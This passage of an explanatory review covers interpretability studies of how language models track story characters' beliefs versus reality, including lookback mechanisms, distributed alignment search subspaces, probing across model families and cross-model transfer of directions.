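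The swaps also worked in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but Prakash and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run the subspace tests on these models. They also tested Qwen on stories with three characters, three objects and three states, and found the same binding and answer lookbacks. This result helps rule out the possibility that the swaps merely disrupted the model. In a story with two drinks, a disrupted model might name the wrong drink, which is also what the algorithm predicts. With three drinks, only one of the two wrong answers fits the prediction. None of the three models could reliably handle three characters once the text included visibility sentences, so the visibility lookback remains untested in these larger stories.

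### What a probe at the last token reads

Zhu et al. and Bortoletto et al. trained their belief probes on the last token, after the model had read both the story and a statement about it. If those models also use lookbacks, the statement may trigger one, and the probe may be reading its result. High accuracy would then show that the model can work out what Noor believes when a statement brings it up, but not that it had stored her belief by the end of the story. This is only a possibility, because nobody has yet tested whether lookbacks operate on true-or-false statements or in a model as small as Mistral-7B.

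The model's activations can't encode Noor's belief before the last sentence of her story, because only that sentence reveals whether she saw the swap. Researchers could test when the belief is encoded by training one probe at the end of the story and another after the statement. If only the second probe worked, the model would probably be computing the belief only when it processes the statement. That would also explain why Bortoletto and colleagues' protagonist probes became less accurate when a sentence about a water valve followed the statement about Noor.

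The choice of label matters as much as the choice of token. At layer 45 of Llama-3-70B, the activation at the final colon apparently encodes "second state" but not yet "coffee". A probe trained to predict the drink would probably fail there, but one trained to predict "first or second" should succeed. Low accuracy at a layer can therefore mean that the model has not yet computed the chosen label, even though the information that leads to the answer is already present.

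### Ignorance is easier than false belief

Many of the tests on CausalToM do not require any notion of belief. When the answer is a drink, it is always the drink that is really in the container. For example, Carla believes that the cup contains coffee, and it does. A model that ignored "Carla believes" and looked up what the cup contains would give the same answer, and most of the swaps would have the same result. Belief and reality differ only when the right answer is "unknown". In those cases the character doesn't know what is in the container, which is simpler than having a false belief about it.

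The algorithm is also least complete at that point. In the pseudocode in the preprint by Prakash and colleagues, the pointer can match the first address or the second, and each match returns a drink. If the question is about Carla and Bob's bottle, the pointer is "second character, first object", which matches neither address, and the pseudocode has no step that produces "unknown". The first character always fills the first object, so whenever the answer is a drink, either the character label or the object label would be enough to find it.

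The templates also limit the findings. Each sentence introduces a character, then an object, then a state, so word order indicates which of these belong together more reliably than usual. A novel that mentions the same cup twenty times would be a harder test. The prompt also defines when a character has a belief, which the model would normally have to work out. Because the experiments use only questions that the model answers correctly, they cannot explain its mistakes or those of the twelve models that failed the initial test.

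Causal abstraction can only test an algorithm that researchers have already proposed. High interchange accuracy means that the model behaves as the algorithm predicts for the pairs they chose, but another algorithm might predict the same answers for those pairs, as "first" and "out of date" do in the barista story. To distinguish between the algorithms, researchers must think of the rival and test pairs for which the predictions differ.

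## How a model keeps belief apart from reality

Unlike most CausalToM stories, the texts that Steele and colleagues wrote for their July 2026 preprint put belief and reality in conflict over the same object:

Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red.

The model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In reality, the cup is" with "red". When asked about Anna's belief, the models, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, answered correctly in 82% to 100% of cases. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, needed a few worked examples first.

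A model could keep the two colours apart in at least two ways. It could store "blue" with a tag that marks it as Anna's belief, or it could store both colours in the same format and let the question determine which to retrieve. Steele and colleagues argue for the second. They find that part of the activations at the colour words holds the colour, and call it the value slot. They find that part of the activations at the last token of the question selects between belief and reality, and call it the router.

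### Training a subspace by its effect

They located both parts with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher decides how swapping activations between two inputs should change the answer, then trains a set of directions until swapping along them has that effect.

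Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes them into two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂. It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

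Suppose a researcher wants to change only the first input of the top row, from 0 to 1, by copying a number from the bottom row. Copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is still "false", because each internal number depends on both inputs. Rotating both rows back by 20 degrees separates the inputs again. The researcher can then copy the first number and rotate forward, which gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the output becomes "true".

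Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model in advance, so DAS learns it. It makes the swap with the RRᵀ formula from the discussion of PCA, and adjusts the directions in R to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(the answer the swap should produce | activation after the swap)

DAS training does not change the model's weights. Unlike the mask that Prakash and colleagues used, DAS can rotate its directions freely, which also makes overfitting easier. Eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain nearly 33,000 numbers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) trained their subspaces on only 160 to 240 examples in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion study of other contexts such as fiction. Results on new examples are therefore essential.

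### One slot for both colours

Steele and colleagues first trained a subspace at the colour word to control the answer about Anna. If the donor text says "green", swapping this part of the activation should change the answer from "blue" to "green". They then used the same subspace on questions about reality. Their measure of transfer compares the two effects, after subtracting the effect of a random subspace:

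transfer = (effect on the other question − random effect) / (effect on its own question − random effect)

A transfer of 0 means the subspace does no better than random directions on the other question, and 1 means it works as well there as on its own question. Steele and colleagues measured transfer both ways between the questions and found averages of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 for Mistral-7B and 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was between 0.80 and 0.97 at five layers spread over the middle half of the model. Replacing colours with materials made little difference in the 14B model (0.94).

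This suggests that the model encodes "blue" in nearly the same way whether Anna believes it or it is true. "Blue" and "red" are at different tokens, but the same set of directions encodes both. The word "slot" can therefore mislead, because a single container would have room for only one colour.

This result is partly due to the training target. The loss rewards a change of colour, so DAS selects for directions that encode colour, and nothing in the loss favours including a tag for Anna's belief. Transfer could still have been low if the model encoded believed and real colours along different directions. High transfer is evidence against that, but a tag could exist elsewhere in the same activation.

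### Stated and inferred beliefs

The text above states Anna's belief outright. In a false-belief task, the reader usually has to infer a character's belief from what the character saw, as in the stories where Carol sees only one of two people paint a cup. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred ones, then tested each on the other kind. Transfer ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 in their main comparison. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the inferred-belief subspace still worked well on stated beliefs (0.89), but the stated-belief subspace did much worse on inferred ones (0.47).

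They also compared the subspaces using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The floor and a wall of a room share one direction, the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°. If the columns of R₁ and R₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of R₁ᵀR₂. The cosines range from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for a shared direction.

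The subspaces for stated and inferred beliefs have eight dimensions each and overlap in about three. Steele and colleagues describe this as a shared core, with a remainder specific to inferred beliefs. A simpler explanation, inferred from the design, is that the overlap may be about three because the stories use four colours. The average activations for four colours span at most three dimensions after centring, so three directions are enough to tell the colours apart, and training puts little pressure on the other five to align. Repeating the experiment with eight colours would show whether the core grows. If it did, its size would reflect the number of answer options rather than a property of belief.

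Inferred beliefs depend on what the text says the observer saw, while stated beliefs rarely do. When Steele and colleagues edited the text so that the observer saw the other painter, the inferred belief changed to the other colour in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. When they added or changed a clause about who saw what, stated beliefs stayed the same in every case for both Qwen models and in 95% of cases for Mistral. Each model answered 200 items.

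They attribute the extra step to a lookback of the kind Prakash and colleagues described. The evidence is indirect because they changed the text, not the activations. It shows that the answer depends on who saw the painting, but not which attention heads use this information.

Later events can also change a model's answer about a belief the text has stated. In a test of GPT-4o mini's answers, the text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, and then somebody repainted the object. The model gave the new colour 91% of the time when the character saw the repainting, and kept the stated colour 84% of the time when the character missed it. The model was therefore not simply naming the last colour in the text, but the test covered only one model and did not examine its activations.

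### The router

If the colour word does not determine whether the model answers a question with the believed or the real colour, something else must. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the question's last token, using donors that mention a different object and a different colour.

Suppose the model completes "The cup is" with "red" by default. The donor text says that Tom believes the door is green. The researchers copy a few dimensions of the activation at the end of a question about Tom's belief into the end of the cup prompt. If the answer stays "red", the copied dimensions have no effect. "Green" would mean they carry Tom's colour. "Blue" would mean they carry only the fact that the question is about a belief, and that the model then retrieved Anna's colour from its own text. "Blue" is the most informative outcome, as "beer" was in the lookback tests.

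The answer changed to "blue" in every case. In the opposite test, copying from a question about reality changed an answer about Anna from "blue" to "red", also in every case. The donor's colour never appeared. Each model had only 90 test items, so the true rate at which the donor's colour appears could still be around 3%, but the contrast with the value slot is very clear.

Steele and colleagues found two subspaces, one that switches answers to the believed colour and one that switches them to the real colour. They count the two as separate if using either one for the other's task recovers less than 0.30 of the effect. In Mistral and OLMo-2, it recovered 0.00 to 0.01. In Qwen2.5-14B, the belief subspace recovered 0.16 and the reality subspace 0.01, and the highest figure they mention for any Qwen model is 0.28. They set the limit before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, so the test is more convincing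 for those two than for Qwen, which came closest to the limit.

The largest cosine between the two routers is 0.19 to 0.28, or an angle of 74° to 79°. The largest cosine between two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would rarely exceed 0.1, so the routers are slightly more aligned than expected by chance.

The separation might also partly reflect wording, because one router changes the answer to a plain question and the other changes the answer to a question that mentions Anna's belief. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't depend on one verb. But this doesn't show whether it would work for a question that conveys belief without such a verb, such as where Anna will look for the blue cup.

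Steele and colleagues also removed the router from the model's own activation, without any donor:

new activation = a − RRᵀa

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Model | Question about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 60 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77 | 2 |

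The answers shifted towards the other colour in the text, so the model had not simply stopped working. Removing the wrong router or a random eight-dimensional subspace had little effect. The wrong router is the better comparison, and the random subspace is a weak one because eight random directions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.2% of an activation's squared length, so removing them would rarely matter.

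A smaller set of experiments tested nested beliefs, such as what Ben thinks Anna believes. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a value subspace trained on ordinary beliefs controlled answers about nested ones with a transfer of 0.90, and transfer from nested to ordinary beliefs was 1.00. In Qwen2.5-14B, nested beliefs had a separate router. Steele and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because each comes from one model.

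In all these tests, "reality" means what the text says is real. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying how models work, examines cases where a character's belief conflicts with what the model learned in training. A model told that James believes a final is in Los Angeles may answer "Los Angeles" even when asked where it really is. It may also answer "New Jersey", from its own knowledge, when asked what James believes. *Mechanist* attributes both errors to interference between competing computations and identifies attention heads whose removal affects them. These "belief heads" might read the router's directions, which would make them parts of one mechanism, but neither study tests this.

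### A perfect probe that misses the switch

Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the colour words to predict whether a colour came from the belief clause or the reality clause. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 1.000 in layers 1 to 28. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, and the researchers kept related items together when they split the data. However, the subspace at those tokens that controls the model's answer works on both kinds of question and does not select between them.

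As a toy example of how both can be true, suppose the activation at the colour word has two numbers, one for the colour and one for the type of clause.

| Text | Colour axis | Clause axis |
|---|---|---|
| Anna believes the cup is blue | 1 | 1 |
| Anna believes the cup is red | −1 | 1 |
| In reality the cup is blue | 1 | −1 |
| In reality the cup is red | −1 | −1 |

A probe that reads the clause axis classifies every row correctly. If later layers copy only the colour axis into the answer, swapping the first number, which gives the position on the colour axis, changes "blue" to "red" in both types of clause. Swapping the second number, for the clause axis, changes nothing. The probe can therefore use parts of the activation that don't affect the answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that DAS allows for this by setting aside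 a subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

The probe's success is also less surprising than it looks, because "Anna believes" comes just before one colour and "in reality" just before the other, and an attention head can copy information from nearby words. A perfect score as early as layer 1 fits this explanation. The label also marks only whether the clause is about belief or reality, so the probe would presumably give the same output if Anna's belief were true.

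The toy example may be wrong to treat the clause axis as unused. When the question is about Anna, the model has to find "blue" and not "red", so something in the activations must link "blue" to her belief. In a lookback, the token that holds a payload also holds the address that leads to it. The probe may be detecting part of such an address, with the value slot as the payload. DAS would miss the address because its training target was a change of colour.

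Steele and colleagues' narrower claim fits this possibility. They say that the value slot does not select the frame, their term for belief or reality, although information about the frame is present at the token. Their broader remark that an intervention at the value token would find no separation goes further than the experiment supports. A direct test would swap the clause components of "blue" and "red" without changing the colours. If the model then answered "red" about Anna and "blue" about reality, the information the probe detects would help select the answer. If its answers stayed the same, the model might be using another token as the address, or the information might have no role in the task.

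A researcher who used only the probe might wrongly conclude that the model separates belief from reality at the colour word, while one who used only the swaps at that word might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't separate them at all. The router is evidence against the second conclusion, but finding it required intervening at another token.

### Could training have invented the mechanism?

DAS might change the model's answer through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme case of this problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it, if the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be as complicated as needed.

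The assumptions explain why. One is that every input produces a different activation, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify exactly which text the model has read. Another is that for every possible answer, some activation produces it. The map can then compute the algorithm's answer and select an activation that produces it. In effect, the map solves the task, and the network only has to supply distinguishable activations.

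Sutter and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can find such maps. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With non-linear maps, they reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task.

Steele and colleagues give several replies across their two papers. Their maps are linear, whereas the theorem concerns unrestricted ones. They compare the effects of their own subspaces with those of random ones. Their own subspaces also correctly predict results beyond their training target, such as the transfer from belief questions to reality questions. Removing the router changes the answer without any donor, which they take as evidence that the model normally uses the router.

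The first reply answers the theorem and is supported by some of Sutter and colleagues' own results. Linear maps did not reach perfect accuracy on untrained models, and their accuracy increased roughly with the model's ability during training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no one had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, which makes linear maps a reasonable default.

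But linear maps can mislead too. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that a linear map's interchange accuracy was higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not manipulate small random networks, but its accuracy rose above chance when they made the hidden layer far larger than the input. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher has proposed. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The problem was worse for maps more flexible than a rotation, so Steele and colleagues' perpendicular directions offer some protection.

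*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a way in which even a single direction can mislead. Suppose an activation contains a number g that is 1 for belief questions and −1 for reality questions, but later layers ignore it. Another number, h, is always 0 in ordinary runs, though later layers would respond if it changed. DAS could choose the direction halfway between them, v = (0.71, 0.71). Swapping along v from a belief question (1, 0) into a reality question (−1, 0) gives

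(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The swap turns a difference in g, which doesn't affect the answer, into a change in h, which does. The answer therefore switches to the believed colour, even though the model normally uses neither g nor h to choose it. The clause information at the colour word shows that activations can contain a perfectly readable signal of this kind.

Steele and colleagues count the removal test as evidence against such an illusion, but it would not rule one out in this example. Removing v from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), so h again takes a value it never has in ordinary runs. If later layers respond strongly enough, the answer to a belief question could move towards reality. Removing v from (−1, 0) sets h to 0.5 and could move the answer the other way. The table shows the same pattern. Removing the random subspace or the wrong router doesn't rule out the illusion either, because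 doing so might leave h almost unchanged.

A stricter test would keep only the part of the router along which ordinary belief and reality questions differ, then repeat the swap. In the example, this leaves g, and the effect disappears. With a router that the model actually uses, the swap should still work. Training DAS on a copy of the model with random weights would also show how much of the effect the search can create by itself.

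Even a subspace that the model uses may encode something simpler than the variable it is named after. Geiger and colleagues trained DAS on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search then split it almost completely into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words. The router might similarly encode the words of the question. The colour-mismatch test rules out a stored colour, and the test with "reckons" and "is convinced" makes a stored verb less likely, but neither shows that the router encodes belief in general.

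### Weak points in the experiments

One of the study's controls failed in the Qwen models. Copying a belief signal into a question already about belief should not change the answer, but sometimes it did. Steele and colleagues attribute this to donor texts whose activations differ slightly from those the model normally produces for such questions. The copied signal must therefore carry more than the fact that the question is about belief, since the donor text and the question already had that in common. In Mistral the control was uninformative, because the answer stayed the same in 67% of cases with the router and 63% with a random baseline. When passing this control is also required, the router result for Qwen2.5-7B holds in only three of five training runs.

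The Qwen2.5-7B results also depend on the sample of stories. Before interpreting the swaps, the researchers required good accuracy on the unaltered belief and reality questions. Qwen2.5-7B met this requirement for both types of question on only one of five samples, while Qwen2.5-14B met it on all five. Slot transfer was more stable, ranging from 0.81 to 0.92 for the 7B model and from 0.89 to 0.96 for the 14B model.

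The stories use a few sentence templates, mostly about the colours of objects. The two controls that address wording most directly, the perfect probe and the router's transfer to other verbs, come from a single model. Steele has released *mental spaces*, a dataset of similar texts with more varied wording, which others could use to repeat the tests. According to its documentation, it is not the exact data used to produce the published numbers.

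## Whether the findings hold across model families, sizes and modalities

The lookback, the value slot and the router come from experiments on a few open models, and most of the belief probes come from others. Whether these findings "generalise" depends on what is supposed to stay the same from one model to the next. There are at least four possibilities, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The probing method works again. A researcher trains a new probe on each model, and it predicts the protagonist label in all of them.
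2. Accuracy varies over the layers in the same way, for example by peaking in the middle of every model.
3. The models use the same mechanism, such as a lookback, to answer questions about belief.
4. A direction from one model works in another, once the researcher has translated it into the second model's activation space.

A finding could hold across models in three senses: probes detect belief in each model, the models store belief in similar ways, or the models use that information to answer. Evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others. Since each model gets its own probe, probes could detect belief in two models that store it quite differently. A direction translated from one model to another could also detect belief in the second model even if that model never uses the information to answer.

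### Probes in twelve models

Bortoletto and colleagues ran the widest test of the probing method, using twelve models. Six are Llama-2 models, with the 7B, 13B and 70B versions each tested as a base model and as a chat model, which Meta trained further on example conversations and then on human feedback. The other six are Pythia models, including five base models and one 6.9B version with extra training on instructions.

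Probing for the oracle label worked in every model, down to the small Pythia-70M. Accuracy rose within the first layers, and it rose faster in larger models.

The protagonist label gave less uniform results. The 80% on Llama-2-13B is a little above the 75% that a linear probe could get from the two raw cues. The 60% on Pythia-12B may not mean much, because it is the best score from 36 probes, one per layer, and luck can inflate the best score. With 160 test pairs, for example, a useless probe's score would typically vary by about four points around 50%, and the best of 36 would average about 58%. The real inflation would be smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, and the test set may also have been larger. Still, the Pythia result provides little support for the idea that probes can find a character's belief in every language model.

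Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that the gap between the families exists because Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text. That is plausible, but the families also differ in the content of their training data and in details of their design, and comparing only two families cannot separate these explanations.

The pattern across layers was more consistent. In most of the twelve models, the oracle label became readable in the early layers and the protagonist label only in the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues also found their best protagonist heads in the middle layers of Mistral-7B.

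This regularity may have little to do with belief. A probe can recover the oracle label in early layers because the statement's wording can hint at it. The protagonist label depends on both the statement and the sentence about what Noor saw, and attention heads need several layers to combine them. Any label that requires such a combination would probably become readable only in later layers.

A variant of the Noor story could test this. In the last sentence, the coworker would either swap the milk back or walk away. Whether "The pitcher contains almond milk" is true in the story would then depend on the same exclusive-or pattern, but nobody would have a false belief. If probes for this label peaked in the same layers, the profile would reflect how transformers combine sentences in general.

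### Fine-tuning

The largest differences within a family came from fine-tuning. Probes on Llama-2-7B-chat beat those on the base model by up to 29 points, and probes on the fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B beat those on its base version by up to 26. Probes on the 7B chat model also beat those on the 13B base model. At 70B, the gain from fine-tuning was marginal.

The 26-point gain from fine-tuning Pythia is less impressive than it sounds. Probes on the fine-tuned model did only about as well as those on Pythia-12B, so they reached about 60%. That would put the base model's probe at 34% or lower in the layer with that gain, well below chance. Part of the gain would then come from the odd below-chance scores disappearing, not from new information about belief.

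Fine-tuning could also change when a model evaluates a statement, without improving how it tracks belief. After reading "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", a base model only has to predict what comes next, which rarely requires checking the sentence against the story. A chat model is trained to respond to what people tell it, so it may be more likely to do that check at the statement's last token, where the probe reads. A researcher could test this by adding an instruction to judge the statement and seeing whether the base model's probes then perform as well as the chat model's.

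The models' answers also suggest a more modest effect on belief. On BigToM's forward-belief questions, Llama-2-13B-chat answered 84% of true-belief stories correctly, against 52% for the base model. On false-belief stories, the scores were 56% and 44%. Most of the improvement was therefore on stories where the character's belief matches reality.

Bortoletto and colleagues also fitted curves to accuracy as a function of model size. They report that accuracy rises logarithmically with size in the base models but linearly in the Llama-2 chat models. With only three Llama-2 sizes, this difference could easily be due to chance.

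### Size and the amount of training text

These probing results concern models from 2023. Trott and colleagues made a broader and newer comparison, but only of models' answers, not their activations. They tested 41 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families on the same 192 passages that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used.

In a regression, larger models were more accurate, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect of its own, and the three factors together explained 44% of the variation between models. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, scored 74.5%, beating OLMo 2 32B, which is more than twice as large. The average over all 41 models was 56.4%, not far above guessing.

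People did better than any of these models. In an earlier experiment by members of the same group, 613 participants each completed one passage, and 82.7% of their answers were correct. Trott and colleagues also tried seven larger models through an online service. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but the best of them, Llama 3 70B Instruct, was right only 73.4% of the time, and the weakest, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, only 57.8%. Phrasing the task as a question raised the instruction-tuned models' average accuracy from 59.4% to 62% but did not help the best ones.

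The verb "thinks" also misled larger models more than smaller ones. It misled people about as much as it misled the median model, but what the character saw affected people's answers more than any model's. Larger models may therefore be better at picking up several cues in the wording of these passages, including cues about what the character knows.

The forty-one models also amount to fewer than forty-one independent cases. When Trott and colleagues compared the models' answers passage by passage, models from the same family clustered together. A base model and its instruction-tuned version share most of their training, so a result that holds for both is closer to one observation than to two.

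Rivière and colleagues separated the effects of size and training by testing models at many points during training. They used the 1B, 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia models of roughly matching sizes, trained on about a tenth as much text. Every Pythia model stayed at chance throughout, as did the smallest OLMo 2 despite its larger training set. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in the first and longest stage of training. Improvement apparently requires both a large enough model and enough text, which may be why Trott and colleagues found no separate effect of text in a regression that did not include the interaction between size and text.

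Too little training data could also explain the weak Pythia probes. If more parameters do not help a model trained on too little text, Pythia-12B might be a poor place to look for belief representations, whatever the method. Testing this explanation on Llama-2 would require checkpoints from its training. OLMo 2 has such checkpoints, so researchers could train protagonist probes at each one and see whether probe accuracy rises before the model's answers improve, at the same time, or not at all.

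In OLMo 2 13B, accuracy rose suddenly on false-belief passages ending in "goes to get", just as it fell on true-belief passages ending in "thinks". In both cases, the model named the original location more often. Some of the late improvement could therefore come from a general tendency to name that location instead of better tracking of who saw what.

For comparison with the belief questions, Rivière and colleagues also asked about plain facts in the same passages. OLMo 2 13B generally learned where the object was at the start and at the end before it learned to answer questions about belief, as one would expect if the first ability supports the second. But the fully trained model could not reliably name the person who had first put the object in its place, and favored the person who had moved it. This is strange because a reader who works out that David still thinks the wine is in the garage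 would normally know that David put it there.

Further training on instructions and preferences mainly improved the 13B model's answers to false-belief passages ending in "goes to get", and left its answers to "thinks" passages almost unchanged. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning does affect some tests of belief, but too narrowly to show up in an average over many models and conditions.

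### The same mechanism, or heads with similar effects?

Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from interventions. Prakash and colleagues got similar results from swaps in two Llama models and one Qwen model, and Steele and colleagues found the value slot and router in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2. Both groups studied only models that already answered well enough, so their findings explain only how models succeed. A model that fails might have a broken version of the same mechanism, a different one, or none.

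*Mechanist* tests smaller models, with as few as 410 million parameters. In its World Cup example, the model has to name Los Angeles when asked where James thinks the final is, and New Jersey when asked where it actually is. The AI system that ran the study ranked attention heads by how much small changes in each head's weights affected the right answer's score, then set the outputs of the highest-ranking heads to zero.

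In Pythia-1B, a single head in layer 4 mattered most for questions about what James thinks. Removing it lowered accuracy on these questions from 86% to 34%, meaning the model now usually gave the real venue. Accuracy on questions about reality remained at 71%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Removing three other heads, in layers 7, 9 and 12, lowered accuracy about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about James to 100%. Removing random heads changed little.

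The next table gives the open models' results in percent. The last column gives the layer, counting from 0, of the head that mattered for James's belief.

| Model | What James thinks | What is real | Layer of head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 46 | 85 | none found |
| Pythia-1B | 83 | 79 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 79 | 99 | 5 |
| OLMo-1B | 73 | 77 | 2 |
| OLMo-7B | 76 | 99 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 84 | 90 | 0 |
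| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97 | 100 | 5 |

In seven of the eight models, one fairly early head strongly affected answers about James. The heads that protect answers about reality varied more across models. Three were enough in the smaller models, but the effect was spread over nine heads in Qwen2.5-3B, and the study needed a set of 25 in each of Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B. *Mechanist* concludes that the mechanism appears to generalize across model families.

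The table supports a narrower claim, that the same search finds heads with similar effects. It doesn't show what those heads compute. As with Anna's blue cup, a model can answer the question about James by copying, because the text names only one city. The head in layer 4 of Pythia-1B might contribute to this copying, and the three later heads might suppress it when the question is about reality. Removing those three heads would then end the suppression, which would produce the 100% accuracy about James.

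Two other observations support this. In the two smaller Qwen models, the head is in the first layer. A head there receives only tokens that no earlier layer has combined, so it cannot take in a finished representation of James's belief, though it might do something more basic that later heads rely on. Also, Pythia-1B was already good at reporting James's belief after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. But according to Rivière and colleagues, Pythia never learned the false-belief task at any size, so whatever lets it repeat a stated belief is evidently not enough for it to infer one.

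Removing the head in layer 4 left text prediction almost unchanged, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that no other head copies repeated words. But several heads could share the copying, with this one being important for short prompts of this form. Adding a second person to the prompt would help test whether the head only copies. If the text also states that Mary believes the final is in Chicago, a head that only copies cities should not favor Los Angeles when the question is about James.

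*Mechanist* could examine only the answers of closed models, because outsiders have no access to their activations. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost always right about reality but reported the stated belief in only 49%, 55% and 69% of cases. These figures come from a multiple-choice stress test, whereas the open models' figures come from comparing the probabilities of two continuations, so the results do not show that GPT-5.4 is worse at this than Pythia-1B. Nor do they show whether the strongest current models have anything like these heads.

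### Carrying a direction into another model

A direction from Llama cannot simply be added to the activations of Qwen. The two models may have vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the seventh number in one has nothing to do with the seventh number in the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dealt with this by learning a translation. They ran pairs of models on the same 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia and fitted a linear map that predicts the activations h_B of one model from the activations h_A of the other:

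h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + c

They also fitted a separate map, M_BA, in the opposite direction. Neither map saw any labels for the concepts that they later tested.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether its answers change. If adding d_A changes the first model's activations, the corresponding change in the second is M_AB d_A, because the constant c appears before and after the change and cancels out. A probe is different, because it turns an activation into a score. To use it in the second model, one first has to express the first model's activation in terms of the second's:

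w_A · h_A ≈ w_A · (M_BA h_B + c′) = (M_BAᵀ w_A) · h_B + constant

The rules are therefore d_B = M_AB d_A for steering and w_B = M_BAᵀ w_A for probing.

A small example shows why steering and probing give different answers. Suppose two models store the same two numbers, but the second model doubles the first number and halves the other. Steering the first model along (1, 1) adds 1 to each number. The equivalent change in the second model is (2, 0.5). A probe with weights (1, 1) adds the two numbers in the first model. To get the same sum in the second model, the probe needs weights (0.5, 2), which undo the doubling and halving.

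Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, which makes six ordered pairs. Their concepts were whether an answer is true, whether a review is positive, and "unknown", meaning that the model cannot produce a correct answer to a question. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Then they calculated how much of the above-chance performance survived the move:

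share kept = (score of the translated probe − 0.5) / (score of the target model's own probe − 0.5)

For example, if the target's own probe scored 0.97, a share of 85% would mean that the translated probe scored 0.90. For steering, the share is the effect of the translated direction divided by the effect of the target's own direction.

| Concept | Share kept by probes | Share kept by steering directions |
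|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| "Unknown" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment, the probe kept a larger share of its performance after translation than the steering direction kept of its effect in 11 of 12 cases. The difference is less certain than this count suggests. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The probes' scores were also near the maximum, which makes the shares look more alike. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted the test material less well than the neutral text, so poor translation may explain some of the lost steering effect.

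None of these concepts is false belief. The closest is "truthfulness", which concerns whether an answer is actually true and involves no character who could be wrong about it. None of the belief studies described so far reports transferring a false-belief direction from one model family to another, so in this body of work the fourth kind of generalisation is supported only for other concepts.

Belief directions are probably harder to transfer between models. Neutral encyclopedia sentences rarely describe someone who has missed an event, so a map fitted to them has few examples of how the two models represent that situation. Prakash and colleagues also found that the directions for a pointer differ between CausalToM and BigToM even within Llama-3-70B, so they are unlikely to transfer to a different model without some loss.

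A successful transfer could also be misleading. If a belief probe in Llama relied on the phrase "does not see", a good translation would preserve that shortcut in Qwen, and the probe would still score well on BigToM.

### The best probe is a poor lever

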